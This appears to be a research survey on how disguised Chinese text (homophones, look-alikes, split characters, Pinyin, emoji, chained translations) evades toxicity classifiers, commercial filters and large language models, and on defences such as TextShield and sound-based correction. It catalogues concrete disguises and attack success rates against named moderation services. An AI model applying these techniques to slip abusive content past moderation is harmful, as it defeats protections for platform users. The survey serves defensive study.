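Sub-character tokenization makes a model immune to one kind of attack. In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced each character, before tokenization, with a short code that spells either its sound or its shape, for example as a sequence of strokes. An ordinary subword method then builds a vocabulary from the codes. The main benefit is speed, because texts need fewer tokens. On long app descriptions, the sound version without index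 numbers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 289 for a character tokenizer.

By default, the code includes an index number that tells homophones apart. Without it, 意, 义, 异 and 议 all become *yì*. If $g$ turns text into codes and $f$ is the rest of the model, then replacing characters with exact homophones turns a text $x$ into an $x'$ with the same codes:

$$g(x') = g(x), \quad \text{so} \quad f(g(x')) = f(g(x)).$$

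The model must give the same answer, whatever its training. Si and colleagues confirmed this by replacing random characters in news headlines with homophones:

| Tokenizer | Clean | 15% replaced | 37.5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 64.1% | 59.0% | 25.2% |
| Subwords | 64.1% | 57.8% | 25.7% |
| Sound codes with index numbers | 63.7% | 56.7% | 27.5% |
| Sound codes without index numbers | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

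The third row is further evidence that features alone aren't enough. That model had access to the sound of every character but was trained only on clean text, and it did no better than the character model until more than 30% of the characters were wrong.

The pronunciation codes protect only against swaps between exact homophones. Replacing 垃圾 (*lājī*) with 辣鸡 (*làjī*) still changes the input because the codes include the tone. Splitting 炸弹 into 火乍弓单 also changes it. Stroke codes don't give the same protection against look-alikes, because few characters have exactly the same strokes. 人 ("person") and 八 ("eight") are an exception.

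The equation also means that the model can't distinguish $x$ from $x'$ even when the writer meant $x'$. 意义 ("meaning") and 异议 ("objection") become the same input, and so do 他 ("he") and 她 ("she"). This seems to matter little for classification, since context usually makes the meaning clear. The version without index numbers lost less than one point on headlines and on sentence inference, and gained half a point on reading comprehension.

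The loss is larger when a model predicts text. In *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, Zheng and Zhou (2026) trained small language models on Chinese Wikipedia, written either in characters or in Pinyin with tone marks. In Pinyin, 全力 ("with full effort"), 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power") all become *quán lì*, and in the most extreme case 41 tokens of the Chinese vocabulary merged into one. Perplexity per character was 15% higher with Pinyin, even though there are fewer possibilities to predict.

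Zheng and Zhou also tested whether the models could pick the right word for a sentence over a word with the same Pinyin apart from tone. In 229 of 1,000 pairs the tones matched too, so the two words were identical input to the Pinyin models. On the rest, the character model chose correctly 96.1% of the time and the Pinyin model 88.9%. The Pinyin model also did worse than the character model when the alternative was a random word (93.9% against 98.6%), so a large part of the gap had little to do with homophones.

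### Errors from typing and speaking

Random homophone swaps imitate real mistakes poorly, so for *READIN* (2023), Si, Zhang and colleagues asked people to re-enter the test questions of four existing datasets. Three people typed each text, each with different Pinyin software, at about 40 characters a minute and without correcting anything. Three others, from a group of ten with various regional accents, read it aloud for speech-recognition software to transcribe. Errors affected 17% to 19% of the characters in typed text and 13% to 31% in spoken text, depending on the dataset.

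Judges shown two sentences, one with a typed error and one with a random homophone, picked the typed error as more likely to come from a real user 87.5% of the time. People tend to get whole words wrong. For example, one typist entered "yjl" for 要尽力 (*yào jìn lì*, "must try hard") and got 药剂量 (*yào jì liàng*, "dose of medicine"), which has the same initials. In a sample of typed errors, 56% came from picking the wrong word from the software's list and 44% from entering the wrong Pinyin, which a code for exact homophones can't undo.

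Ordinary models did much worse on these texts:

| Test | Clean | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs with the same meaning | 78.9% | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Question pairs with different meanings | 65.8% | 81.9% | 87.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 69.8% | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 44.9% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| Translation into English (BLEU score) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

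The scores for question pairs move in opposite directions because the model, a Chinese RoBERTa, relied on shared characters. Errors leave two questions with fewer characters in common, so the model judged more pairs to be different, whether or not they were.

Si and colleagues then tried doubling the training data with random homophone swaps. For RoBERTa, this raised accuracy on spoken pairs with the same meaning from 27.8% to 39.8%, but lowered it on pairs with different meanings from 87.8% to 78.3%. In reading comprehension, it lowered accuracy by ten points on clean text and by about eight on both typed and spoken text. Training on altered text can therefore fail badly when the alterations are unrealistic.

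The same training worked better with sub-character tokens. This comparison used smaller BERT-type models and only the pairs with the same meaning:

| Tokenizer | Homophones in training | Clean | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | No | 75.8% | 49.6% | 42.2% |
| Subwords | Yes | 69.8% | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Sound codes | No | 74.0% | 50.9% | 45.2% |
| Sound codes | Yes | 73.7% | 54.2% | 52.9% |

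On spoken text, sound codes alone added 3.0 points and homophone training alone added 4.1, but together they added 10.7. RoChBert showed the same pattern, though the errors here were not designed to fool a model. Some of the gain may come from labeling more question pairs as the same regardless of meaning, as happened with RoBERTa. Scores for pairs with different meanings would help rule that out.

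## Correcting text before classification: TextShield and Chinese spelling correction

RoCBert and RoChBert change the model that processes the text. A defender can also correct the text before it reaches the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) tried this in English by placing a model that recognises misspelled words in front of the classifier. Chinese text is harder to correct because a wrong character is usually still a valid one, and Chinese has no spaces to show which word it belongs to.

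*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) combines both approaches by repairing a text with a translation model and then classifying it with a network that takes in the sound and shape of the characters. Researchers from Alibaba and several universities built the system.

### One comment, step by step

Li and colleagues illustrate the system with a comment that calls an author an idiot (智障, *zhìzhàng*) and his novel rubbish (垃圾, *lājī*) that nobody would want to read. An attack replaced one character in each insult and inserted a "t" into 没有 ("there isn't").

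| Stage | The three words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 智障, 垃圾, 没有 | 98.3% toxic |
| After the attack | 智樟, 垃极, 没t有 | 71.3% normal |
| After translation | 智障, 垃极, 没有 | 74.2% toxic |
| After adding sound and shape | 智障, 垃极, 没有 | 98.2% toxic |

The translation model repaired two of the three words but missed 垃极. 极 (*jí*) sounds and looks much like 圾 (*jī*), which is presumably why the classifier's confidence recovered once it could use the characters' sound and shape.

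The translation model works like one that turns English into Chinese, except that its input and output are both Chinese. One half of the model reads the altered sentence $x$. The other half writes the repaired sentence $x^*$ one character at a time, searching for the sentence with the highest probability:

$$p(x^* \mid x) = \prod_t p(x^*_t \mid x^*_1, \dots, x^*_{t-1}, x).$$

The repaired sentence can be shorter or longer than the altered one. This matters for split characters, since turning 火乍弓单 back into 炸弹 ("bomb") replaces four characters with two.

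Li and colleagues trained one translation model for abuse and another for pornography, each on two million pairs of altered and original sentences. Half of the pairs came from film comments and half from the abusive or pornographic data. A program created the altered sentences with six kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a meaningless character | 没有 → 没t有 | Longer |
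| Convert to Pinyin, sometimes with an error | 智障 → "zhi zhang" or "zhi zha.ng" | Longer |
| Split characters | 炸弹 → 火乍弓单 | Longer |
| Use the traditional form of a character | 裸体 ("nude") → 裸體 | Same |
| Substitute a look-alike | 赌博 → 堵搏 | Same |
| Substitute a homophone | 色情 → 涩情 | Same |

After translation, the classifier gets a learned vector, a shape vector and a sound vector for each character. "Early fusion" joins the three before a single network processes them. "Intermediate fusion" processes each kind in its own network and then joins the outputs. The researchers tried both methods with a TextCNN (a CNN for text) and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions).

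### Posts that people disguised themselves

For the most realistic test, Li and colleagues collected 4,000 disguised posts from Chinese social media, half abusive and half pornographic, and checked by hand that each contained at least one altered word. The next table shows how many of these posts a TextCNN trained on undisguised posts detected. The columns separate posts with at most one altered word from those with more than three.

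| Defence | Abuse, at most one | Abuse, over three | Pornography, at most one | Pornography, over three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| Pycorrector | 49.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Baidu's corrector | 49.8% | 45.7% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Sound and shape, early fusion | 79.0% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 71.8% |
| Translation | 85.7% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Translation, sound and shape, early fusion | 92.3% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

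Neither Pycorrector, a free Chinese spelling corrector, nor Baidu's commercial one helped much with abusive posts, and Pycorrector left them further from the intended text. Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn a text into a correct reference version, divided by the number of words in the reference. For the abusive posts, it was 0.292 before correction, 0.319 after Pycorrector, 0.291 after Baidu's corrector and 0.122 after translation.

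Sound and shape features alone raised detection of the least altered abusive posts by 30 points, whereas ChineseBERT's features added only 3.5 points under Argot. This may be because people posting insults change the words that seem risky, while Argot searches for the changes that do the most damage to one particular model. When Li and colleagues ran such a search, the same features helped much less, as described below.

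The two parts of TextShield seem to complement each other. Translation repaired over 60% of the inserted characters in the real posts, but fewer than 20% of the homophones in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. The classifier uses pronunciation, so it can still recognise many of the homophones that translation misses. It also doesn't need to recognise every word, because one clear insult is often enough to classify a post.

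Every post in this test was toxic, so the percentages are detection rates, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The test doesn't show how TextShield treats harmless wordplay such as 李姐 ("Miss Li") for 理解 ("understand"). The ordinary test posts don't show this either, because the researchers had removed those with altered words.

### Undisguised text and determined attackers

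A corrector also processes the many undisguised posts, and it can damage them. On these posts, the undefended TextCNN classified abuse with 88% accuracy. Pycorrector lowered this to 84% and Baidu's corrector to 85%. Li and colleagues examined the new errors and found that both correctors had mistaken some toxic words for misspellings and changed them.

TextShield lowered accuracy less. With intermediate fusion, accuracy stayed at 88% for abuse detection and fell from 90% to 89% for pornography detection. The paper reports a loss of under one point for the full system, but early fusion lowered accuracy by two points with both networks on both tasks.

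Li and colleagues then attacked the defended classifiers with the TextBugger search, replacing its English changes with the six Chinese ones and allowing it to alter up to four words. They did this in two ways. In a transfer attack, they took 1,000 altered texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier and submitted them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the program ran a new search against the whole system, including the corrector. These are the success rates for abuse detection with the TextCNN:

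| Defence | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| Baidu's corrector | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Sound and shape, early fusion | 35.4% | 68.7% |
| Translation | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Full system, early fusion | 11.1% | 24.0% |
| Full system, intermediate fusion | 8.8% | 21.9% |

Against the full system, the more realistic adaptive attack succeeded more than twice as often as the transfer attack, but TextShield still cut its success rate by about three quarters. For pornography, the result was similar with intermediate fusion (23.6%) but weaker with early fusion (33.9%).

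The attacks that still worked relied heavily on Pinyin, especially with a full stop inside a syllable ("zhi zha.ng") or a capital letter ("Zhi zhang"). A short program could undo many of these changes by removing stray punctuation and capitals before translation, and Li and colleagues propose a similar step as future work. They also found that longer posts were easier to attack, probably because this type of translation model handles long sentences poorly. They didn't test a white-box attack.

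Li and colleagues ran the same search against four commercial filters, from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase. It succeeded 87% to 94% of the time on abuse and 81% to 90% on pornography, changing fewer than two words on average. The companies had said their filters could handle look-alikes and homophones, yet on abuse the attack fooled all four more often than it fooled the undefended TextCNN. On pornography, only Huawei's and NetEase's filters did better than the TextCNN, by less than three percentage points. The comparison with TextShield is less fair, because they trained their classifiers on posts from the same collection as the test and their translation models on the attack's own kinds of change, while the companies had prepared for neither. The results date from 2020, and the services have probably changed since.

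### Trained and tested on the same changes

The automatic attacks used the same six kinds of change as TextShield's training pairs, so they did not test how well it handled unfamiliar kinds. This is the main objection to these results, and it also applied to RoCBert's.

Li and colleagues justify their choice by noting that over 98% of the real disguises they examined fit one of the six categories. This is reasonable for the posts they collected, and the detection rates above 90% on those posts support it. But a disguise that fits a category can still be hard to repair. The translation model left most of the real homophone disguises, one of the six categories, unrepaired.

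Comparing word error rates before and after translation shows how much the model lost on real posts:

| Text | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, altered by the program | 0.198 | 0.051 | 74% |
| Abuse, disguised by people | 0.292 | 0.122 | 58% |
| Pornography, altered by the program | 0.199 | 0.056 | 72% |
| Pornography, disguised by people | 0.337 | 0.197 | 42% |

The training therefore carried over only partly to real disguises, and the tests on program-generated text overstate how well the translation model works. The real posts also contained more errors to begin with, which may explain some of the gap.

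The 98% figure also appears to come from the same posts used in the test, so it doesn't measure how well the categories cover disguises that people invent later. Emoji, numerals such as 4 for 死 ("die") and mergers such as 酱紫 don't fit neatly into any of the six. A useful experiment would train the translation model on five kinds of change and attack it with the sixth. Without that experiment, TextShield's results are good evidence about the disguises common in 2020 but weak evidence about new ones.

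### Why ordinary correctors fail

Spelling correctors are designed to fix accidental errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Chinese Spelling Correction* and trace most errors in its data to typing software, speech recognition and image recognition. Under the standard definition they give, a corrector takes a sentence of $n$ characters and returns a corrected sentence of $n$ characters. Because the length can't change, a corrector can replace 堵 with 赌, but it can't delete the "t" from 没t有, rejoin 火乍 or turn "zhi zhang" into two characters. Inserted characters and Pinyin were the most common disguises in the real posts that TextShield had to process, so this definition excludes many of the corrections a defender needs.

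Disguised posts also contain far more errors than correctors usually handle. By the survey's figures, CSCD-NS, a collection of Weibo posts, has about one error per 115 characters. SIGHAN15, a collection of writing by people learning Chinese, has one per 33. The abusive posts in the TextShield test needed about three edits for every ten words. *CRASpell* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that correctors based on BERT do poorly on text with several typos. A corrector uses the neighbouring characters to decide what a wrong one should be, which is difficult when the neighbours are wrong too.

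A third problem is that correctors are biased toward common words. *EdaCSC* (2024) cites an earlier finding that pretrained models tend to replace a wrong character with a commonly used one, whether or not the writer meant it. One large training set for correctors takes its sentences from the *People's Daily*, an official newspaper that presumably prints few insults. A corrector trained on such text would treat a rare insult as a mistake, which is consistent with the false corrections that Li and colleagues observed.

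The way training data is produced can make this worse. Researchers often create errors by replacing characters at random or by collecting mistakes from speech and image recognition. Yu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Corpora from a Model Calibration Perspective for Chinese Spelling Correction*, found that both methods also produce false errors, which can lead a model to change correct text. They used a corrector trained on random replacements to filter the recognition errors, and a simple BERT model trained on the filtered data made fewer false corrections.

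Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, describe a related weakness. A corrector needs to know which characters people confuse and which sentences make sense. Fine-tuned BERT models learned too much about the particular confusions in their training data and too little about which sentences make sense, so they handled new kinds of error badly. Hiding 20% of the correct characters during training made the models rely more on context and improved the results. Attackers keep changing their disguises, so this weakness matters more for a filter than for a spelling checker.

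Researchers have also attacked correctors directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, note that correctors can fail even on errors in their "confusion sets", the lists of easily confused characters used to build many of them. Their method repeatedly searches for a corrector's weak spots and adds the errors it finds to the training data, which made several correctors more robust on three datasets. An attacker could use the same search, since a filter that depends on a corrector has the same weak spots.

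### Large language models as correctors

Large language models were slow to overtake older correctors. In *C-LLM* (2024), GPT-4 had an F1 of 54.4 out of 100 for correcting characters on CSCD-NS, compared with 65.5 for a fine-tuned BERT. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, language models typically fall short because they change the length of the sentence and replace correct words with more common ones, for example changing 服务生 ("server") to 服务员 ("waiter"). They also fail to account for pronunciation. Given 生学宴, a typo for 升学宴 (*shēngxuéyàn*, a party for starting at a new school), a model wrote 生日宴 ("birthday party"), keeping the wrong character and changing a correct one.

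Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction*, obtained much better results. On the same CSCD-NS test, DeepSeek-V3 reached 69.4 when its instructions included ten worked examples. The researchers also dropped the equal-length rule and built a test that includes missing and extra characters. Their own method needs no training. It gives each possible correction $y$ of a sentence $x$ a score, which in its basic form is

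$$s(x, y) = \log p(y \mid \text{instructions}, x) + \log p(y) - D(x, y).$$

The first term is the probability the language model assigns to $y$ when prompted to correct $x$, and the second measures how natural $y$ is on its own. $D$ adds a penalty for each change, which discourages over-correction. The penalty is 3.75 for replacing a character with one of the same sound, 5.40 for replacing it with one of a similar shape, 8.50 for an insertion and 9.00 for a deletion. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0 on the new test. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost a hundred times larger, scored 54.6 with worked examples. An earlier version of the method that kept the equal-length rule scored 41.5.

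These penalties suit accidental errors better than deliberate disguises. Changing 堵博 to 赌博 carries a penalty of 3.75, so the two probabilities together must improve by a factor of $e^{3.75}$, or about 40. Changing 火乍弓单 to 炸弹 takes two deletions and two replacements, for a total penalty of 25.5, so they must improve by a factor of more than 100 billion. 火乍弓单 is so strange a string that correcting it might sometimes meet even that requirement, but Zhou and colleagues tested only accidental errors.

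More recent work keeps the same focus. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) fine-tunes a single model in two stages to correct both spelling and grammar. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes several projects that use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good corrections, partly to reduce over-correction. One of them, CEC-Zero, needs no human corrections because it groups a model's candidate answers by meaning and rewards those that agree with the consensus. This may work badly for a disguised insult if most of the candidates share the same harmless reading.

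Ma and colleagues tested how well correctors restore disguised toxic words. Their own method searches for listed toxic words by sound. They used the homophone version of ToxiCloakCN and a set of COLD sentences disguised in the same way. The F1 scores below are for whole sentences, and a sentence counts as correct only if the system restores every disguised character and changes nothing else.

| System | ToxiCloakCN | COLD |
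|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, a BERT corrector that also learns pronunciation | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned on disguised posts | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' earlier equal-length method | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| Search by sound, accepting every match | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| Search by sound, checked by BERT | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| Search by sound, checked by a language model | 70.0 | 88.5 |

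These disguises swap one character for another, so the equal-length rule can't explain the failures. Being good at fixing typos evidently doesn't make a model good at undoing disguises. SCOPE had an F1 of 78.1 for correcting single characters in ordinary misspelled text, but only 2.2 on ToxiCloakCN. On the same measure, DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4 on CSCD-NS and 8.6 on ToxiCloakCN, though for ToxiCloakCN it had a short instruction and no worked examples.

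The check after the search matters most for avoiding false corrections. On ToxiCloakCN, accepting every match restored 77.8% of the disguised characters, but only 9.7% of the changes were right. When a language model decided which matches fit the sentence, the method restored 64.1% of the characters, and 90.4% of its changes were right. The method also works for look-alikes if a list of similar shapes replaces the list of similar sounds. In that test, it handled 94.9% of ToxiCloakCN sentences correctly, compared with 67.9% for the equal-length method.

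However, this test has a similar problem to TextShield's. The program that disguised the ToxiCloakCN posts took its targets from a list of toxic words, and Ma and colleagues searched for words from a cleaned version of that list. For COLD, they used one list for both purposes. The scores therefore don't measure how often people on a real platform use toxic words that aren't on the list. Ma and colleagues expect the list to need regular updates as slang changes, while the pronunciations of Chinese characters stay fairly stable.

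## Large language models tested on disguised Chinese

A large language model can restore a disguised word and judge the sentence in one step, so a platform could use it instead of a separate corrector and classifier. The model may miss a disguised insult because it can't recover the original word, because it recovers the word but doesn't classify the sentence as toxic, or because it reads the text literally when the prompt doesn't mention disguises. A better prompt can fix the last problem, but it can't supply knowledge of Chinese that the model lacks.

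### Eight disguises, nine models

Yang, Cui and colleagues built ToxiBenchCN, a test covering an unusually wide range of disguises, for *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They took 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences from an existing collection. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words, and human checkers agreed with its choice 98.6% of the time. A program then disguised those words in eight ways, changing 28% of a sentence's characters on average. Four native speakers rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything below 3, leaving 20,087 disguised texts.

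The tests covered nine models available by early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and six from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Air, Qwen-turbo, Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). The table shows the share of toxic sentences the models flagged when given instructions in Chinese. The averages cover all nine models.

| Disguise | Example | Readability | Average | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
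|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86% | 81% | 83% | 91% |
| Homophones | 汉奸 → 韩箭 | 4.2 | 51% | 49% | 39% | 68% |
| Pinyin initials | 杀人 → SR | 3.5 | 57% | 56% | 42% | 79% |
| Look-alikes | 比 → 此 | 3.7 | 69% | 67% | 60% | 86% |
| Split characters | 精 → 米青 | 3.5 | 69% | 74% | 56% | 83% |
| Emoji | 杀 → a skull | 3.9 | 74% | 73% | 59% | 90% |
| Changed order | 计算 → 算计 | 3.8 | 77% | 79% | 64% | 90% |
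| Full Pinyin | 孽畜 → "nie chu" | 4.4 | 79% | 89% | 74% | 94% |
| Traditional characters | 脑瘫 → 腦癱 | 4.5 | 90% | 94% | 82% | 95% |

Seven of the nine models flagged fewer than 60% of the sentences with homophones, and the same seven flagged fewer than 60% of those with Pinyin initials. People had little trouble reading the homophones but found the initials fairly hard. In one sentence, 汉奸 (*hànjiān*, "traitor") became 韩箭 (*hánjiàn*, "Korean arrow"), and GPT-4o found nothing toxic in it.

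The effect looks much larger than in ToxiCloakCN, where homophones lowered GPT-4o's F1 by only 0.069, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. ToxiBenchCN also altered the toxic words specifically, whereas ToxiCloakCN replaced any term in its dictionary.

A high detection rate can be misleading. GPT-4o flagged sentences more often when they were disguised with traditional characters than when they were undisguised, although the meaning was the same, so unusual writing itself seems to make some models more likely to flag text. Qwen-turbo caught 86% of the disguised sentences on average, compared with 70% for o3-mini. But Qwen-turbo's F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was slightly lower (0.64 against 0.65), which implies that it flagged more harmless text.

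### Examples, fine-tuning and false alarms

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini on three of the disguises. They either added ten examples of each disguise, with explanations, to the prompt or fine-tuned the model on 10, 20 or 40 examples. They also wrote a longer prompt that told the model to look for possible toxicity, restore any disguised words and only then judge the sentence.

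| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Restore first, then judge | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

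After fine-tuning on ten examples, the model caught almost all the toxic sentences but also flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are toxic, all of them disguised. The fine-tuned model would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless posts. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model would catch about 90 and wrongly flag about 400.

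Yang and colleagues warn that examples in the prompt can also cause over-flagging, but the increase was small, both here and for DeepSeek-V3 (from 2.2% to 2.5%). However, the harmless sentences had no added disguises, so these rates may understate over-flagging of harmless wordplay such as 李姐 ("Miss Li") for 理解 ("understand").

The models often labelled a text correctly but misread the disguised word. One sentence said that a man looked like a monkey, with 猴 ("monkey") split into 犭侯. GPT-4o-mini correctly called it toxic but read 犭侯 as 狗 ("dog"). Native speakers found that the model misread 73% of the texts with split characters with examples in the prompt, 74% after fine-tuning and 48% when it restored the words first. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, the samples probably had only about 20 to 30 texts.

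### Attacks designed for smaller models

Attacks developed for older classifiers also work on large models, though less well. In the *Journal of Software* study mentioned earlier, the strongest of nine attacks on ChatGPT succeeded more than 40% of the time. 张 also converted the study's success rates into a robustness score, and ChatGPT scored nearly 20% higher than Chinese BERT at classifying news and opinions. The score is calculated from the success rates with a formula, so a 20% higher score doesn't mean that 20% fewer attacks succeeded. ChatGPT has run on many models, so this 2025 result may not apply to the current one.

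Huang and Chen (2025), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, used more indirect disguises. Their program can translate 幼稚 (*yòuzhì*, "naive") into English and then write the English word's sound in Chinese characters, giving 拿衣服 (*ná yīfu*, "take clothes"). It can also use Pinyin, initials, look-alikes and split characters, and combine several steps. To keep the result readable, it gives each altered text $x'$ a score that favours short chains:

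$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{1 - P(y \mid x')}{L},$$

where $P(y \mid x')$ is the victim model's confidence in the correct label $y$ and $L$ is the total number of steps between the original words and their replacements.

This search needs confidence scores, which chatbots don't reliably provide. Huang and Chen therefore altered texts to fool their own model, then tested them on two Chinese chatbots, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. Each table cell shows accuracy before and after the change.

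| Texts | ERNIE Bot | Tongyi Qianwen |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaway reviews | 89.2%, 57.7% | 84.7%, 66.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 86.3%, 50.6% | 86.8%, 62.1% |
| Offensive posts | 93.1%, 86.4% | 92.2%, 82.7% |

The chatbots handled offensive posts much better than reviews. Huang and Chen suggest that the rest of an offensive post usually reveals its tone, so a model can label it correctly without decoding the altered words. The offensive posts were also more than twice as long as the reviews, which gave the models more context. Baidu's commercial filter did far worse, and its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 25.2%. However, the attack could query that filter directly.

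Three people tried to restore 50 original sentences from each dataset. Huang and Chen measured the results with Word Mover's Distance, which estimates how far apart two texts are in meaning. The altered texts were 0.507 from the originals on average, and the readers' versions were 0.179 away, so readers recovered much of the meaning but not all of it. Texts altered by a simpler attack called WordChange started at a similar distance (0.528), but readers got much closer to the originals (0.084), so the longer chains make texts harder to read. The chatbots didn't attempt this task, so the study can't show whether they misunderstood words that people understood.

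### Recovery, judgement and instructions

The idiom task in *Phun-Bench* tests only whether a model can recover the original idiom from a disguised one. For example, 仁截帝聆 stands for 人杰地灵 (*rén jié dì líng*, roughly "a great place produces great people"). GPT-4o (2024) restored 61.8% of the idioms, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) restored 97.7%. Native speakers restored nearly all of them.

GPT-4o had most of the knowledge it needed to recover the disguised idioms. In separate tests, it correctly converted 99.6% of them to Pinyin and identified 94.6% of the idioms from their Pinyin. Applying the two steps in sequence would have restored about 94% (0.996 × 0.946). Many of its failures to recover a word therefore came from not following these steps, which a model can be instructed to do.

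Undisguised text is the simplest test of whether a model can judge toxicity, because there are no disguised words to recover. In ToxiBenchCN, GPT-4o missed 18.7% of the undisguised toxic sentences and 51.0% of the versions with homophones. The homophones therefore raised the miss rate by about 32 percentage points, and GPT-4o might have missed many of the other sentences in that 51.0% even without them. Restoring the original words also can't help when a text only implies its insult. *Harder to Defend* (2026) examines this kind of toxicity in Chinese.

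Detection rates depend heavily on the instructions. The main ToxiBenchCN prompt didn't mention disguises, and it told models to mark sentences as harmless if their meaning was unclear and they contained no insult. A model that couldn't interpret 韩箭 was therefore following instructions when it marked the sentence as harmless. Giving GPT-4o the instructions in English instead of Chinese lowered its detection rate on the same homophone sentences from 49.0% to 20.9%. The prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to restore words first raised its detection rate for split characters from 59% to 97%, but some of that gain may have come from the worked examples in the same prompt. A cleaner test would add only the request to look for disguises.

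Models make mistakes even when prompted to look for disguised text. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* describes a test on real Google Maps reviews in which the prompt defined coded language and gave examples. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini found 80% of the coded reviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%, but about a third of the reviews each flagged weren't coded. Only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews in an ordinary sample were coded, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flagged reviews in normal use.

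### Models released in 2026

Some newer models are good at recovering disguised text when asked. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,600 artificial messages that directed people to websites. The messages were disguised with homophones, look-alikes, split characters, extra symbols and altered web addresses. The models had to restore each message, identify its purpose and find the address.

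| Model | Correct address | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2% | 16.1% |

The last column is a strict measure because a single wrong character counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's restored messages differed from the originals by only about one character in 90. The models didn't have to judge whether the messages were harmful, so the test mainly measures how well they recover the original text.

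In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recover the meaning of disguised Chinese text and classify it. They split characters or replaced their parts with similar symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") became 力口 when split, or カロ when its parts were replaced with Japanese letters. Two annotators correctly identified 99% of the altered characters without context. Twelve models each had to transcribe a text, write out the intended message and label it hostile, abusive, benign or too unclear to judge.

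The next table covers 157 texts in which the researchers replaced every character they had a substitute for. It shows how many of each model's correct labels stayed correct after the change, with and without a warning that the text might be disguised.

| Model | Split characters | Symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1%, 97.2% | 91.5%, 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2%, 91.9% | 85.4%, 85.4% |
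| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2%, 90.5% | 76.9%, 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6%, 87.1% | 66.7%, 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0%, 85.6% | 66.7%, 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3%, 71.9% | 62.8%, 58.1% |

The disguises hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but GPT-5.5 got a third fewer labels right when the text contained symbols from other scripts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which these scores don't cover.

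The warning helped GPT-5.5, but averaged over all twelve models and different amounts of alteration, it preserved only 1.0 to 1.4 points more of the correct labels. However, both prompts asked for the intended message, so the models had a reason to decipher the text even without the warning. A prompt that asked only for a label would be a better comparison.

Wang and colleagues also recorded where each answer first went wrong. About 25% of the answers had a faulty transcription, 12% had an acceptable transcription but a faulty restoration, and 33% went wrong only at the label. Judgement therefore seems to be the biggest problem, though the models also mislabelled about half of the undisguised texts. Some of those labels were debatable, since the annotators had agreed only weakly at first (kappa 0.33).

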